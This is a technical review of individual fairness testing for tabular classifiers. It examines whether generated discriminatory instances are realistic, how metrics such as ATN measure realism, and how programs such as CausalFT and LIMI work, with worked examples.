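*Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* (Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called IFT-V, in which testers look for discriminatory instances that are also valid, rather than for as many instances as possible. Its preliminary evaluation suggests that many of the instances found by leading programs may be invalid. The paper sets out a research direction, so this finding supports checking validity but does not establish a general rate of invalid instances. Any such rate would also depend on the validity rules, since a longer list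 would make more records invalid.

Monjezi and colleagues write that their program DICE, which tests every combination of sex, race and age, may create some unrealistic people, and that this may contribute to false positives. For example, DICE may give a married person with a long career the age of a teenager. If the model's outputs for the two versions differ, the record meets the definition of a discriminatory instance. It is a false positive only in the sense that the difference may never affect a real applicant.

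### Remedies that keep raw values

The simplest remedy is to take real records and change only the protected attribute. All the other values then come from one real person, although the new sex or age can still clash with them. Remi, a program presented in *Fairness Invariants*, builds each pair from a record in the dataset and adjusts values that depend on the protected attribute.

The drawback of this method is that it can supply only a limited number of discriminatory instances. If 4% of the records in Adult's training set were discriminatory, for example, it would supply about 1,300, whereas ADF generated 47,644 for sex alone. This limit matters little for showing that a fault exists, but it matters more for retraining. The method would also miss a fault that affects only people who are not in the dataset.

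New records can preserve the dependencies between attributes if the tester knows how the attributes are generated. In one of Remi's tests, a short program generates job applicants and adds 5 to the college rank of those whose ethnicity value is above 10, so every applicant's college rank fits their ethnicity. Remi drew 30,000 applicants and found that the hiring decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%. Testers rarely have such a program for real applicants, so they would have to estimate the dependencies from data.

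Another option is to search only near real seeds, for example by allowing at most two attributes to change and returning to the seed after each attempt. This keeps test cases close to real records and makes them easier to inspect. But even one change can make a record invalid, such as changing "husband" to "wife" in a man's record. Searching only near seeds also makes it harder to find faults that require several changes at once.

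Written constraints deal with such cases directly. Monjezi and colleagues suggest rules of this form:

age below a set limit ⇒ not married

A program can reject any record that breaks a rule, but it wastes the work of generating that record. If only a quarter of the candidates pass, it must generate four, on average, for each one it keeps. SG could avoid much of this waste because its constraint solver could take the rules as extra conditions.

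A record that breaks the rules can also be repaired. The program in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* changes a record and then moves it to a nearby one that satisfies all the rules. This did not require much larger changes on Adult or on a tax dataset, where the final records were less than 10% further from the originals than those of competing methods. On a separate census dataset, they were up to 31% further.

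The rules are harder to write than to enforce because any combination of attributes may contain a dependency, and thirteen attributes form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. *TabChange* (2026), which presents a method for changing one attribute and adjusting the related ones, describes explicit constraints as unscalable for this reason. A short list of rules can still cover the most obvious contradictions.

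Constraints can also exclude real people. Du and Chen avoid constraints on protected attributes because these may themselves be discriminatory. Their example is very talented students who graduate from university unusually young. A constraint that sets a minimum age for holding a degree would remove these students from the test, even though a model may treat them badly because they are unusual.

Even a perfect set of rules guarantees only that each record is valid. A record of a married man who lives with his parents breaks no rule, but if half the married men in a test set lived with their parents, the set would not resemble the population.

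### What CausalFT adds

CausalFT, by Du and Chen, uses the dependencies between attributes to guide existing test generators. It first splits the data, with 70% for training the model and 30% for testing. It then works in four stages:

1. It infers a causal graph from the training data and finds the unprotected attributes that the protected one directly influences.
2. It estimates how strongly each of them acts together with the protected attribute on the outcome, and selects the strongest as a companion.
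3. It runs the chosen generator with both attributes fixed, so the search changes only the others. The two records in a pair may differ in the companion as well as in the protected attribute.
4. It looks for real test records to replace one member of any pair that differs in the companion, so that the final pair differs only in the protected attribute.

On the Adult dataset, CausalFT selected family relationship to vary with sex, native country with race, and marital status with age. Changing one attribute in a pair without the other can break the dependency between them. During the search, CausalFT can compare a male husband with a female wife, which is more plausible than a female husband. But the final stage requires the two records to match on every attribute except sex, so it can produce the female husband again.

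Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six generators, four models and eight datasets. It improved results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, but the gains were often modest. An example is the share of generated records that were discriminatory when the model was a five-layer network trained on Adult and the protected attribute was sex.

| Generator | Without CausalFT | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2% | 28.4% |
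| EIDIG | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| NeuronFair | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| SG | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| ExpGA | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| BREAM | 25.0% | 26.6% |

Du and Chen measured the share of discriminatory records and two gaps between groups in the model's decisions. None of these measures shows whether the generated records resemble real people. Du and Chen call a pair "invalid" if its records differ in more than the protected attribute, whether or not both people could exist.

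Du and Chen argue that CausalFT's design makes its test cases realistic. CausalFT keeps each value within its observed range, which gives the same protection as clipping. It also requires one member of each pair to come from the original test data, which they say ensures that the combination of values is realistic. If the program follows this rule strictly, every final pair consists of a real record and a copy with a different protected value. A tester could then find all of these pairs by running the discrimination check on the test data, without a search.

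The published counts do not fit the strict rule that each pair must contain an original test record and differ only in sex. German Credit has 1,000 records, 300 of them in the test set. If sex has two values, at most 300 pairs can meet the rule. Even with five values, the limit would be 1,200. For the five-layer network, Du and Chen report an average of 3,953 pairs, of which 704 needed repair. Most of the other 3,249 cannot contain an original test record, so the pairing rule does not guarantee that they are realistic. Their unprotected values, apart from the companion attribute, may have been drawn at random from each attribute's range. Random draws like these can produce a dataset in which 13% of the records describe female husbands.

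## Measuring how realistic the generated records are

A generated set may include records of people who could not exist, or its mix of people may be very different from the real population's. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) treats these as separate problems of validity, which is whether each row obeys the rules of its domain, and fidelity, which is how closely the whole set matches the real distribution. Fairness testers use "realism" or "naturalness" to mean fidelity, and their best-known score measures only fidelity.

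### Comparing columns and pairs of columns

The simplest check compares how often each value of an attribute occurs. If R and S are the real and generated shares of value v, the total variation distance is:

TVD = ½ × Σᵥ |Rᵥ − Sᵥ|

The Synthetic Data Vault (SDV), a software project for making and scoring artificial tables, documents a score called *TVComplement*. It equals 1 − TVD, where TVD is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares. If the real shares of two values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the generated shares are 0.45 and 0.55, each share is off by 0.15. The distance is then ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, and the score is 0.85.

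For numerical columns, the score is one minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of real and generated records at or below any given value. If 70% of real people but 50% of generated ones work at most 40 hours a week, and the gap is no wider at any other number of hours, the score is 1 - 0.2 = 0.8.

Neither score can detect impossible combinations of values. To look for these, a tester can apply the total variation distance to a table of value pairs, which gives the contingency similarity. The table below shows this calculation for a set in which sex and family relationship were drawn separately, using the approximate shares in Adult.

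| Combination | Real share | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Male husband | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Female husband | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Any other man | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Any other woman | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Every row is off by about 0.13, so the distance is 0.26 and the pair scores 0.74, although both columns score a perfect 1.

Xiao and colleagues combine the two kinds of score in their Average Tabular Naturalness (ATN):

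ATN = ½ × (average column score + average pair score)

They use contingency similarity for any pair of columns that includes a categorical one, and compare Pearson correlations for numerical pairs. ATN ranges from 0 to 1, and they report it as a percentage.

Averaging makes ATN insensitive to a single broken relationship between attributes. With 78 pairs of attributes, as in Adult, a loss of 0.26 on one pair lowers the pair average by 0.0033 and ATN by 0.0017. A set in which 13% of the records are female husbands could therefore score 99.8% if everything else matched. Errors in a single column lower ATN much more because they also count in the pair scores, and a categorical column's own score is the upper limit for all its pairs with other categorical columns.

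In *OmniSynth*, Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness by experiment. They damaged two health datasets in controlled ways, 100 times for each kind of damage and sample size, and checked whether the scores fell. When they introduced a correlation between two columns, the pair score barely changed. The likely reason is that their score, like ATN's, averages over all pairs, although it uses a different correlation coefficient.

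One remedy is to average only the pairs that are strongly related in the real data. According to SDV's *Quality*, the project's standard report has done this since version 0.27.0 of its scoring library. It keeps a pair only if the Pearson correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5, or if Cramér's measure of association between categories exceeds 0.3. ATN uses every pair, and most are weakly related. Xiao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.09 among Adult's attributes.

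### The 2023 results

Xiao and colleagues used ATN to compare six earlier programs with their own, LIMI, which searches the latent space of a GAN. All seven programs tested neural networks. The team drew a random sample as large as the original dataset from each program's discriminatory instances, computed its ATN, and averaged the results of ten draws. Some programs had found too few instances in an hour to fill a sample, so the team removed the time limit for this experiment.

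| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas | SG | ExpGA | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | LIMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 50.5% | 43.2% | 41.2% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| Adult, race | 48.0% | 46.1% | 48.8% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 66.9% | 81.9% |
| Adult, age | 46.2% | 46.0% | 50.2% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| German Credit, sex | 67.8% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
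| German Credit, age | 65.0% | 54.5% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Bank, age | 60.9% | 41.8% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| MEPS, sex | 69.5% | 53.0% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.9% |
| Average | 58.3% | 48.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 81.3% |

LIMI came first in every setting. The three gradient programs followed, within two percentage points of one another, and the three older black-box programs came last. Xiao and colleagues also reported LIMI first, white-box programs second and black-box programs last when they measured distances to real records and trained classifiers to detect the generated ones.

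They attribute the gradient programs' lower scores to unrestricted changes in raw values, whereas the GAN restricts LIMI's changes. For the black-box programs, they only "speculate" that randomness lowers the scores of Aequitas and SG, and that crossover and mutation lower ExpGA's.

The scores are best compared within a row. Zhu and colleagues found that the same damage produced different scores on their two datasets, and advise against comparing absolute scores across datasets. LIMI's scores of 82.9% on MEPS and 80.2% on German Credit therefore do not show that its MEPS records are more realistic.

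### What the scores leave open

The results support only the conclusion that LIMI's instances match the columns and pairs of columns in the original data better than the other programs' instances do. They do not show that white-box search produces more realistic instances than black-box search, since LIMI, which had the highest scores, is a black-box program.

The gap between Aequitas and the gradient programs could also come entirely from their starting points, which are random for Aequitas and real for the others. But starting points can't explain all the results, because SG and ExpGA both draw on real records and still scored below Aequitas on average. This fits the idea that SG's constraint solver and ExpGA's crossover and mutation make the records less realistic, but no experiment isolated those steps.

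LIMI's score reflects its GAN more than its search. LIMI uses CTGAN, a GAN for tables, whose training pushes the generated distribution towards the real one. An exact match would have an ATN of 100%. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) tests CTGAN on Adult without any search for discrimination, using the same column and pair measures. It reports errors of 16.84% for columns and 20.23% for pairs, equivalent to an ATN of about 81.5%. LIMI scored between 81.0% and 82.1% on Adult, so its search apparently neither improved nor reduced the realism of the GAN's output by much. The same paper introduces TabSyn, a newer generator with errors of 0.58% and 1.54%, equivalent to an ATN of 98.9%. The gap between the two generators is about 17 percentage points, as large as LIMI's lead over ADF on Adult.

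A low ATN can also come from people who are uncommon but possible. About 90% of the people in Adult were born in the United States. A program that draws native country evenly from about 41 codes would pick the United States 2.4% of the time, and the column would score about 13%, even though a person from any of those countries could exist. ATN measures how common the generated people are, and a tester looking for faults that affect minorities may have good reason to generate uncommon ones.

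Even real records would not score 100% if the tester selected only those the model discriminates against, because they tend to lie near the decision boundary and so are not a random sample. Suppose husbands make up 40% of a dataset but 70% of the real records whose decision flips. That column would get 0.7 if it were scored as husband or not husband. The published results don't show whether LIMI's 81% is far below what real discriminatory instances would score, or close to it.

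Xiao and colleagues had the data to find out. They ran the discrimination check on the original records, and the decision flipped for 16.3% of them with race on Adult, 42.2% with age on German Credit and 11.7% with sex on MEPS. On Adult that is more than 5,000 real records, enough for a stable ATN. German Credit would supply only 93 for sex, and small samples score lower by chance, so the generated sets would have to be equally small. This comparison and a few others would settle most of the open questions:

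| Set to score | What the tester would learn |
|---|---|
| A separate random sample of real records | The highest score to expect at that sample size |
| Real records whose decision flips | The score of realistic discriminatory instances |
| CTGAN's output without a search | How much LIMI's search changes the score |
| ADF's seeds, changed at random by as much as ADF changes them | Whether following the gradient costs realism |
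| Records with every column drawn independently | The score of a set with no relationships at all |

*Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) trains a classifier on generated records and tests it on real ones. It uses training on separate real rows as a ceiling and training on independent columns as a floor. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 10,000 Adult rows, real data scored 0.909, independent columns 0.510 and CTGAN 0.878, which is near the top of the range. ATN has no such reference values, so a reader cannot tell how good 81% is.

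If real discriminatory records are plentiful, a tester could use them as the reference set instead of the whole dataset. The score would then measure whether generated discriminatory instances resemble real ones.

### Relationships among many columns

Scores for pairs of columns can miss relationships that involve three or more. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) illustrates this with a physical system of two balls, where mass depends on density and volume, and gravitational force depends on mass and distance. SMOTE, which makes new rows by interpolating between existing ones, did well on the conventional measures, but its rows broke most of the physical laws.

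An alternative measure, global utility, tests how well each column can be predicted from all the others. If a model trained on the generated data predicts real values about as well as one trained on real data, the generated data have preserved the relationships between columns. If many generated records listed husbands as female, a model trained on them would predict sex poorly, because "husband" would no longer indicate a man. The measure doesn't require a known causal graph, but it is another average over the whole set, so it cannot identify which records are wrong.

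### Distance to the nearest real record

A tester can score each generated record by its distance to the closest real record. Xiao and colleagues average the Euclidean distances and treat a smaller average as a sign that the records are more realistic.

When categories are stored as integer codes, distance to the nearest real record can make an implausible record look more realistic than a plausible one. Changing a real husband's sex from 1 to 0 gives a record at most 1 away from a real one, whereas a plausible man who works five hours more than anyone otherwise like him is 5 away. Rescaling the columns and counting a changed category as one difference would help with the codes, but a female husband would still differ from a real record in only one attribute. Distance is better at detecting records that differ greatly from real ones in many attributes.

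A program can also get a perfect distance score by copying the training data. In privacy research, a very small distance is a bad sign because the record may reveal information about a real person. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of table generators, counts a larger distance as better and penalizes exact copies. A tester who uses a distance score from a synthetic data library should check whether the library treats smaller or larger distances as better.

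The tester can use real data to choose a sensible cut-off. They set aside some real records, measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the rest, and flag a generated record only if its own distance is greater than, say, 99% of those distances.

*One Table, Many Queries* also lists separate scores for whether generated records fall where real data lie (precision) and how much of the real data they cover. Precision suits fairness testing better, because discriminatory instances should resemble real people but don't need to cover the whole population. ATN combines both, so it penalizes a set of records for concentrating on one kind of person even if the records are ordinary.

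### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Another approach is to mix real and generated records and train a classifier to separate them. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, which is the best result for the generator, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Unlike ATN, this check can in principle use any combination of columns.

In practice, the result depends on the classifier. Xiao and colleagues used logistic regression and a support vector classifier. Logistic regression gives each value a weight and adds up the weights. If the generated set has the same column averages as the real one, including the share of each category, the best weights are all zero and the AUROC is 0.5. A set generated by drawing sex and relationship separately would therefore get a perfect result, even though 13% of its records are female husbands. A decision tree could detect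 these records by splitting on relationship and then on sex.

Published results vary widely too. *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features* (2026) gives CTGAN a detection score of 0.08 (higher means harder to detect) and a column score of 0.90 on Adult. *TabKDE* (2026) gives CTGAN a detection score of 0.59 on the same dataset. The two papers also rank generators differently. TabSyn is easier to detect than TabDDPM, another recent generator, in *Cascaded Flow Matching* (0.42 and 0.73), but slightly harder in *TabKDE* (0.99 and 0.98). Differences in classifiers, training or data preparation could all contribute. Zhu and colleagues also found that classifier-based scores were sometimes unstable. A tester should therefore report the classifier used, and preferably include a tree-based one, as *One Table, Many Queries* does alongside logistic regression.

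Detectability has the same problem as ATN when the generated set contains only discriminatory instances. A classifier might separate even real people near the decision boundary from the rest of the population, so a detectable instance isn't necessarily unrealistic. Training the classifier to separate generated discriminatory instances from real discriminatory instances would avoid this.

### Rules mined from the data

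Checking each record against rules shows whether it is realistic and why. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports how well generated tables satisfy the constraints of the real data, alongside column, pair and classifier scores. For fairness testing, the natural measure is the share of discriminatory instances that break no rule. This fits the aim of IFT-V, Kitamura and colleagues' framework for finding valid instances.

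If nobody has written the rules, a program can look for combinations that are missing from the real data. In N records, two independent values with shares p and q should occur together about N × p × q times. In Adult's training set, this expected count is large for "female" and "husband", but only 0.3 for two values held by 100 people each, so the absence of such a rare pair is not evidence that it is unrealistic.

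The cut-off for the expected count has to rise with the number of pairs tested. When an unrelated pair is expected to appear 5 times, the chance that it never appears is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so a program testing 1,000 such pairs would find about seven false rules. With an expected count of 15, the chance falls to about 3 in 10 million. But a higher cut-off also misses genuine rules about small groups. The program must also tolerate a few exceptions, or a single data-entry error could make it miss a rule.

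Real records that the program did not use for mining can be used to check the rules. If 5% of these records break at least one rule, a 5% violation rate among generated records is not evidence of a problem. The high violation rates for counterfactual explanations would be easier to interpret alongside the violation rate for real records.

*Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) uses two related scores, Invented and Coverage, for combinations of two values. CTGAN did better at coverage than at avoiding invented combinations. This is a reason to check LIMI's records for impossible pairs, even though their ATN is high.

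### Human judgement

People can recognize some impossible records that an average score misses, and their judgements can also be used to test automatic checks. The most detailed evidence concerns images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared the results of two automatic validators with the judgements of 220 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site.

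Five programs generated images that made a classifier fail. Each produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and four also produced 20 photographs each. Two people judged each image, choosing what it showed or saying that it did not belong to the category. Riccio and Tonella dropped any image whose validity the two judges disagreed on. The automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, each used a network trained to compress and reconstruct the original images. They rejected images that the network reconstructed badly, on the assumption that these were unlike the training data.

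The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human verdict 78% of the time on average. That sounds reassuring, but people accepted most of the images too. The published counts cover 914 images on which both people agreed, and people considered 819 of them valid. A validator that accepted everything would have been right about 90% of the time. What matters more is how many of the 95 invalid images the validators caught:

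| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that people rejected | 19 | 70 | 6 | 95 |
| Of these, rejected by DAIV | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Of these, rejected by SelfOracle | 0 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections came from one program, DeepJanus, which drew house numbers in black and white. SelfOracle rejected 75 of that program's 76 images, including 46 that people could read. The unfamiliar style triggered the rejections, regardless of whether the image showed a number. On photographs, both validators accepted every image, including those that people saw as incoherent patches, because the small-scale features resembled those of real photographs.

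Both kinds of error can also occur with tables. A real but unusual person may be far from the training data, like a readable black-and-white house number. A record of a female husband combines familiar values in a way that makes no sense, like the incoherent photographs. The figures may not carry over from images to tables, but they are a good reason to test any automatic check on known invalid records before relying on it.

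Searching a latent space did not guarantee valid images either, and the quality of the generator limits what such a search can achieve. Sinvad, a program that changes the latent vectors of a generative model, produced photographs that both validators always accepted, but people accepted only 60% of the photographs on which they agreed. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 364 human evaluations, found that simple generative models were good enough for handwritten digits, while diffusion models produced more valid test images on complex datasets.

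Human judgement is harder to apply to tables because, as Jiang and colleagues note, they do not lend themselves to intuitive inspection. Most people would recognise that a record of a married five-year-old is unrealistic, but few could say whether a particular mix of occupation, hours and capital gains is plausible. A fair test would show assessors real and generated records in random order, with the codes translated into words, and ask whether each could describe a real person. The share of real records they reject would show how often they mistake unusual records for impossible ones.

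## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

A latent-space search changes the input of a generative model, which then generates the whole record, instead of changing attributes separately as raw-value perturbation does. LIMI (Latent Imitator), the program by Xiao and colleagues whose records scored highest for naturalness, searches the latent space of a GAN.

### From a vector to a record

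*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu et al., 2019) introduced CTGAN, the GAN for tables that LIMI uses. One neural network, the generator, turns a vector of random numbers into a record. A second, the critic, scores real and generated records, and training adjusts the generator until the two sets of scores are hard to tell apart. The vector usually has 128 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the latent space is the set of all such vectors.

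CTGAN builds a record in three steps:

1. It joins the random vector z to a condition, which names one category that the record should have, such as "female".
2. It passes the result through two hidden layers of 256 units each.
3. It computes every attribute from the same hidden values. For occupation, it computes a score for each category, adds random noise and picks the category with the highest result.

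Numerical attributes need an extra calculation because their values often cluster around several peaks, as they did in 57 of the 123 numerical columns that Xu and colleagues examined. CTGAN outputs a choice of peak and a position a relative to it. The value is then:

centre of the peak + 4 × standard deviation of the peak × a

If weekly hours have a peak at 40 with a standard deviation of 3, a position of 0.25 gives 43 hours.

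A simplified generator shows why slightly changing the latent vector changes several attributes together. Suppose one number, z₁, determines three attributes through the formulas below, and the generator chooses the category with the higher score.

| Output | Formula | z₁ = 0.2 | z₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "husband" | 2z₁ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score for "own child" | 1 − z₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score for "married" | 3z₁ | 0.6 | 1.2 |
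| Score for "never married" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weekly hours | 40 + 10z₁ | 42 | 44 |

Moving z₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 turns a never-married child of the household into a married husband who works two more hours. Family relationship and marital status change together because both depend on z₁. In CTGAN, training creates such links because the critic learns to recognize combinations missing from the real data. The links are imperfect even in the simplified generator, where any z₁ between 0.30 and 0.33 gives a married child of the household.

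The same z can decode to different records if the condition or the random noise changes. LIMI's formulas treat the record as a function of z alone, so a tester should keep the condition and noise fixed to see the effect of changing z.

### LIMI step by step

LIMI needs a trained generator and a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a million random vectors and decode them into records.
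2. Query the tested model on every record, and save its decision and its confidence.
3. Drop the vectors for which the confidence is below 0.7.
4. Assemble 50,000 vectors for each decision, duplicating some at random if too few qualify.
5. Fit a linear classifier to these 100,000 vectors. Its dividing line is the surrogate boundary, w·z + b = 0.
6. Move each of the million original vectors straight onto the surrogate boundary.
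7. Add one candidate on each side of the new position.
8. Decode the three candidates and run the discrimination check on each in turn, stopping at the first success.

The check changes the protected attribute in the decoded record, not in the vector. LIMI stops at the first success, so each starting vector yields at most one discriminatory instance.

Steps 6 and 7 take three short formulas. Let ‖w‖ be the length of w, and let u = w/‖w‖ be the vector of length 1 that points the same way. Then:

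- distance to the surrogate boundary: d = (w·z + b) / ‖w‖
- projection onto it: z₀ = z − d·u
- candidates on either side: z₀ + λu and z₀ − λu

Here λ is the step size, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.3. Take a latent space with two dimensions, where w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4). The length of w is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is:

d = (3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 5) / 5 = 4

Moving back by 4 along u gives z₀ = (3 − 2.4, 4 − 3.2) = (0.6, 0.8). This point lies on the surrogate boundary because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 5 = 0. The two side candidates are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

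ADF approaches the decision boundary in several steps and computes new gradients at each one. LIMI reaches its surrogate boundary in one calculation because that boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it has the same direction from every latent vector on the same side.

The projection also changes the vector only slightly. It moves the vector in one direction and leaves its random components in the other 127 unchanged. A random vector of 128 numbers has a length of about 11, but its average distance to a flat boundary through the centre of the space is only about 0.8. This may be why LIMI's records score about as well as those CTGAN produces without any search.

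Xiao and colleagues write that LIMI needs only the model's predictions, but the confidence filter in step 3 needs scores as well. A tester who sees only the model's decisions would have to leave the filter out.

### Counts and speed

LIMI found more discriminatory instances in an hour than any program Xiao and colleagues compared it with. The table compares its counts with the highest count from any other program in the same test.

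| Dataset and protected attribute | Neural network: LIMI | Neural network: best other | Random forest: LIMI | Random forest: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 86,065 | 40,877 | 13,360 | 10,283 |
| Adult, race | 132,018 | 11,991 | 10,398 | 1,316 |
| Adult, age | 148,221 | 45,615 | 14,185 | 9,402 |
| German Credit, sex | 164,569 | 158,687 | 15,010 | 7,338 |
| German Credit, age | 261,504 | 43,202 | 11,972 | 7,908 |
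| Bank, age | 145,901 | 24,691 | 6,578 | 6,104 |
| MEPS, sex | 109,701 | 32,580 | 3,958 | 3,865 |

On neural networks, LIMI found about 50 instances a second on average, compared with 24 for ExpGA and 2 for NeuronFair. Its lead over the next-fastest method ranged from 4% for sex on German Credit to elevenfold for race on Adult. On random forests, it found between one and four instances a second, and its lead on Bank and MEPS was small.

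These speeds probably exclude the time needed to train the GAN, which averaged 13 minutes, because Xiao and colleagues time the generation procedure, and their algorithm takes the trained generator as an input. If training took 13 minutes of the hour, LIMI would still lead on every neural network. On random forests, its counts would fall to about 5,150 on Bank and 3,100 on MEPS, below SG's 6,104 and 3,865. But the generator does not depend on the model under test, so a tester has to train it only once for each dataset.

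The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for an outside tester. LIMI sends a million records to the model before it tests any pairs. At ten queries a second, this would take about 28 hours.

The counts are weak evidence of how well LIMI targets discriminatory cases. In the three neural-network settings with sex as the protected attribute, dividing the counts by the speeds gives running times of 34 to 40 minutes, so LIMI had presumably reached its limit of a million test cases. If so, 16.5% of its cases were discriminatory on German Credit and 11.0% on MEPS. The decision flipped for 15.5% and 11.7% of the real records in those datasets. Unless LIMI discarded many duplicates, it succeeded about as often as a tester who checked real records at random. However, it produced many more discriminatory instances: 109,701 on MEPS, compared with about 1,800 among the 15,675 real records at the 11.7%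 rate.

LIMI can also provide starting points for other programs. Xiao and colleagues used it to generate up to 1,000 starting points in the global phase and left the local phase to programs such as ADF. This raised those programs' counts about 1.65 times on average. But the local phases still change raw values, so the final records lose some of the generator's protection against unrealistic values.

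### What the surrogate boundary contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested the surrogate boundary by replacing it with a random one. On Adult, the average count fell from 56,637 to 8,418. The first figure matches LIMI's average for the three protected attributes with a step size of zero, so the comparison apparently left out the side candidates and isolated the effect of the boundary.

A nearly sevenfold difference is good evidence that the surrogate boundary helps, but the count for the random boundary is puzzlingly low. Projecting vectors onto a random boundary near the centre of the latent space should leave them about as typical as before, so they should decode to records of ordinary people. Changing race flips the network's decision for 16.3% of the real people in Adult, and changing age flips it for 26.9%. At such rates, a million records would contain well over 100,000 instances. Perhaps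 the random boundary lay far from the centre, the run covered far fewer records, or decisions flip much less often for CTGAN's records than for real ones. A simpler control would be to decode the original million vectors without moving them.

The step-size test gives less support for the side candidates than it first appears to. The averages below cover all seven neural-network settings.

| Step size λ | Average instances in an hour |
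|---|---|
| 0 | 73,315 |
| 0.1 | 123,147 |
| 0.2 | 127,651 |
| 0.3 | 149,711 |
| 0.4 | 124,376 |
| 0.5 | 121,846 |

With a step of zero, the three candidates are the same vector. Any other step gives three different candidates, so the increase from 73,315 to 123,147 may come from the extra attempts rather than from a better position.

The peak at a step of 0.3 may not be real either. It appears only in the four settings where LIMI ran for the full hour. The best step was 0.1 or 0.2 in the three settings where it finished early. A faster run at 0.3 would produce this pattern, because extra speed raises the count only when time is the limit. The safest conclusion is that any step from 0.1 to 0.5 works about equally well.

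A flat boundary is a strong simplification, since neural networks usually have curved ones. Xiao and colleagues justify it with studies that found that, for any yes-or-no property, a flat boundary in a GAN's latent space approximately separates the vectors with the property from those without it. They then measured how well the surrogate separates vectors with favourable decisions from the rest. The table gives the AUROC over all one million vectors as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50%.

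| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.4% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| German Credit | 67.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Bank | 85.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| MEPS | 84.1% | 97.2% | 90.5% |

For the neural networks, the surrogate fit better on the confident vectors used to train it, at 82.2% to 96.7%. The weaker fit over all vectors matters more, because LIMI moves all of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low figures for German Credit to the dataset's small size, since a network trained on 600 records may overfit and then behave erratically on new ones.

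The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the surrogate boundary is in the right place. Shifting a flat boundary without rotating it changes b but not the ranking of the vectors, so a misplaced boundary can have a perfect AUROC. The misplacement still affects LIMI's projection, which depends directly on b. The training set makes a misplaced boundary more likely because it contains no vectors from the uncertain zone where the real boundary lies.

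A flat boundary cannot approximate some decision rules well. Suppose a model approves middle-aged applicants and rejects younger and older ones. If age increases steadily along one direction of the latent space, the approvals form a band with rejections on both sides, and a single flat boundary can follow only one edge.

As with other black-box programs, a poor fit wastes some of LIMI's attempts but adds no false instances. LIMI had its worst fit on German Credit but also its highest counts, probably because the network's predictions flip so often on that dataset that it hardly matters where LIMI searches. The fit would matter more on a fairer model.

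A tester with extra queries could also correct the position directly. The tester starts with two vectors that get opposite decisions, queries the model at their midpoint, keeps the half where the decision changes, and repeats. Ten queries shrink a gap of 4 to about 0.004, and the method works for a boundary of any shape.

### Whether the generator has learned the population

CTGAN limits how realistic LIMI's records can be, but it was a clear advance in 2019. On eight real datasets, it beat one older statistical method on seven and another on all eight. None of the three earlier GANs tested beat either method on more than three datasets.

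Later tests against known constraints were less favourable. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained CTGAN and four other generators on six datasets, each with between 4 and 31 constraints. In a dataset of hospital records, for example, a patient's highest haemoglobin level cannot be below the lowest. The share of CTGAN's generated records that broke at least one constraint was 3.1% on the best dataset, 11.8% and 41.6% on two lending datasets, and 99.9% on the hospital records. Across all five generators, the share exceeded half in 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset.

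These rates do not transfer directly to LIMI. The constraints were inequalities between numbers, some involving up to 17 attributes, and the datasets had 24 to 109 attributes. Adult has 13 attributes, mostly categorical, and few of its rules take this form. A longer list of constraints also gives each record more ways to fail. But the results show that a generator can break a rule that every real record satisfies, so records from a GAN cannot be assumed valid.

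Stoian and colleagues also built a constraint layer that corrects each record after the generator produces it. The layer adjusts the attributes in a set order and changes each value as little as possible. Suppose the rules are that x₁ must be at least x₂, and that x₂ must be greater than 5. If the generator outputs (7, 3), the layer leaves x₁ at 7 and raises x₂ to 5.1. If it outputs (3, 3), the layer raises both to 5.1. No corrected record broke a constraint in any of their tests.

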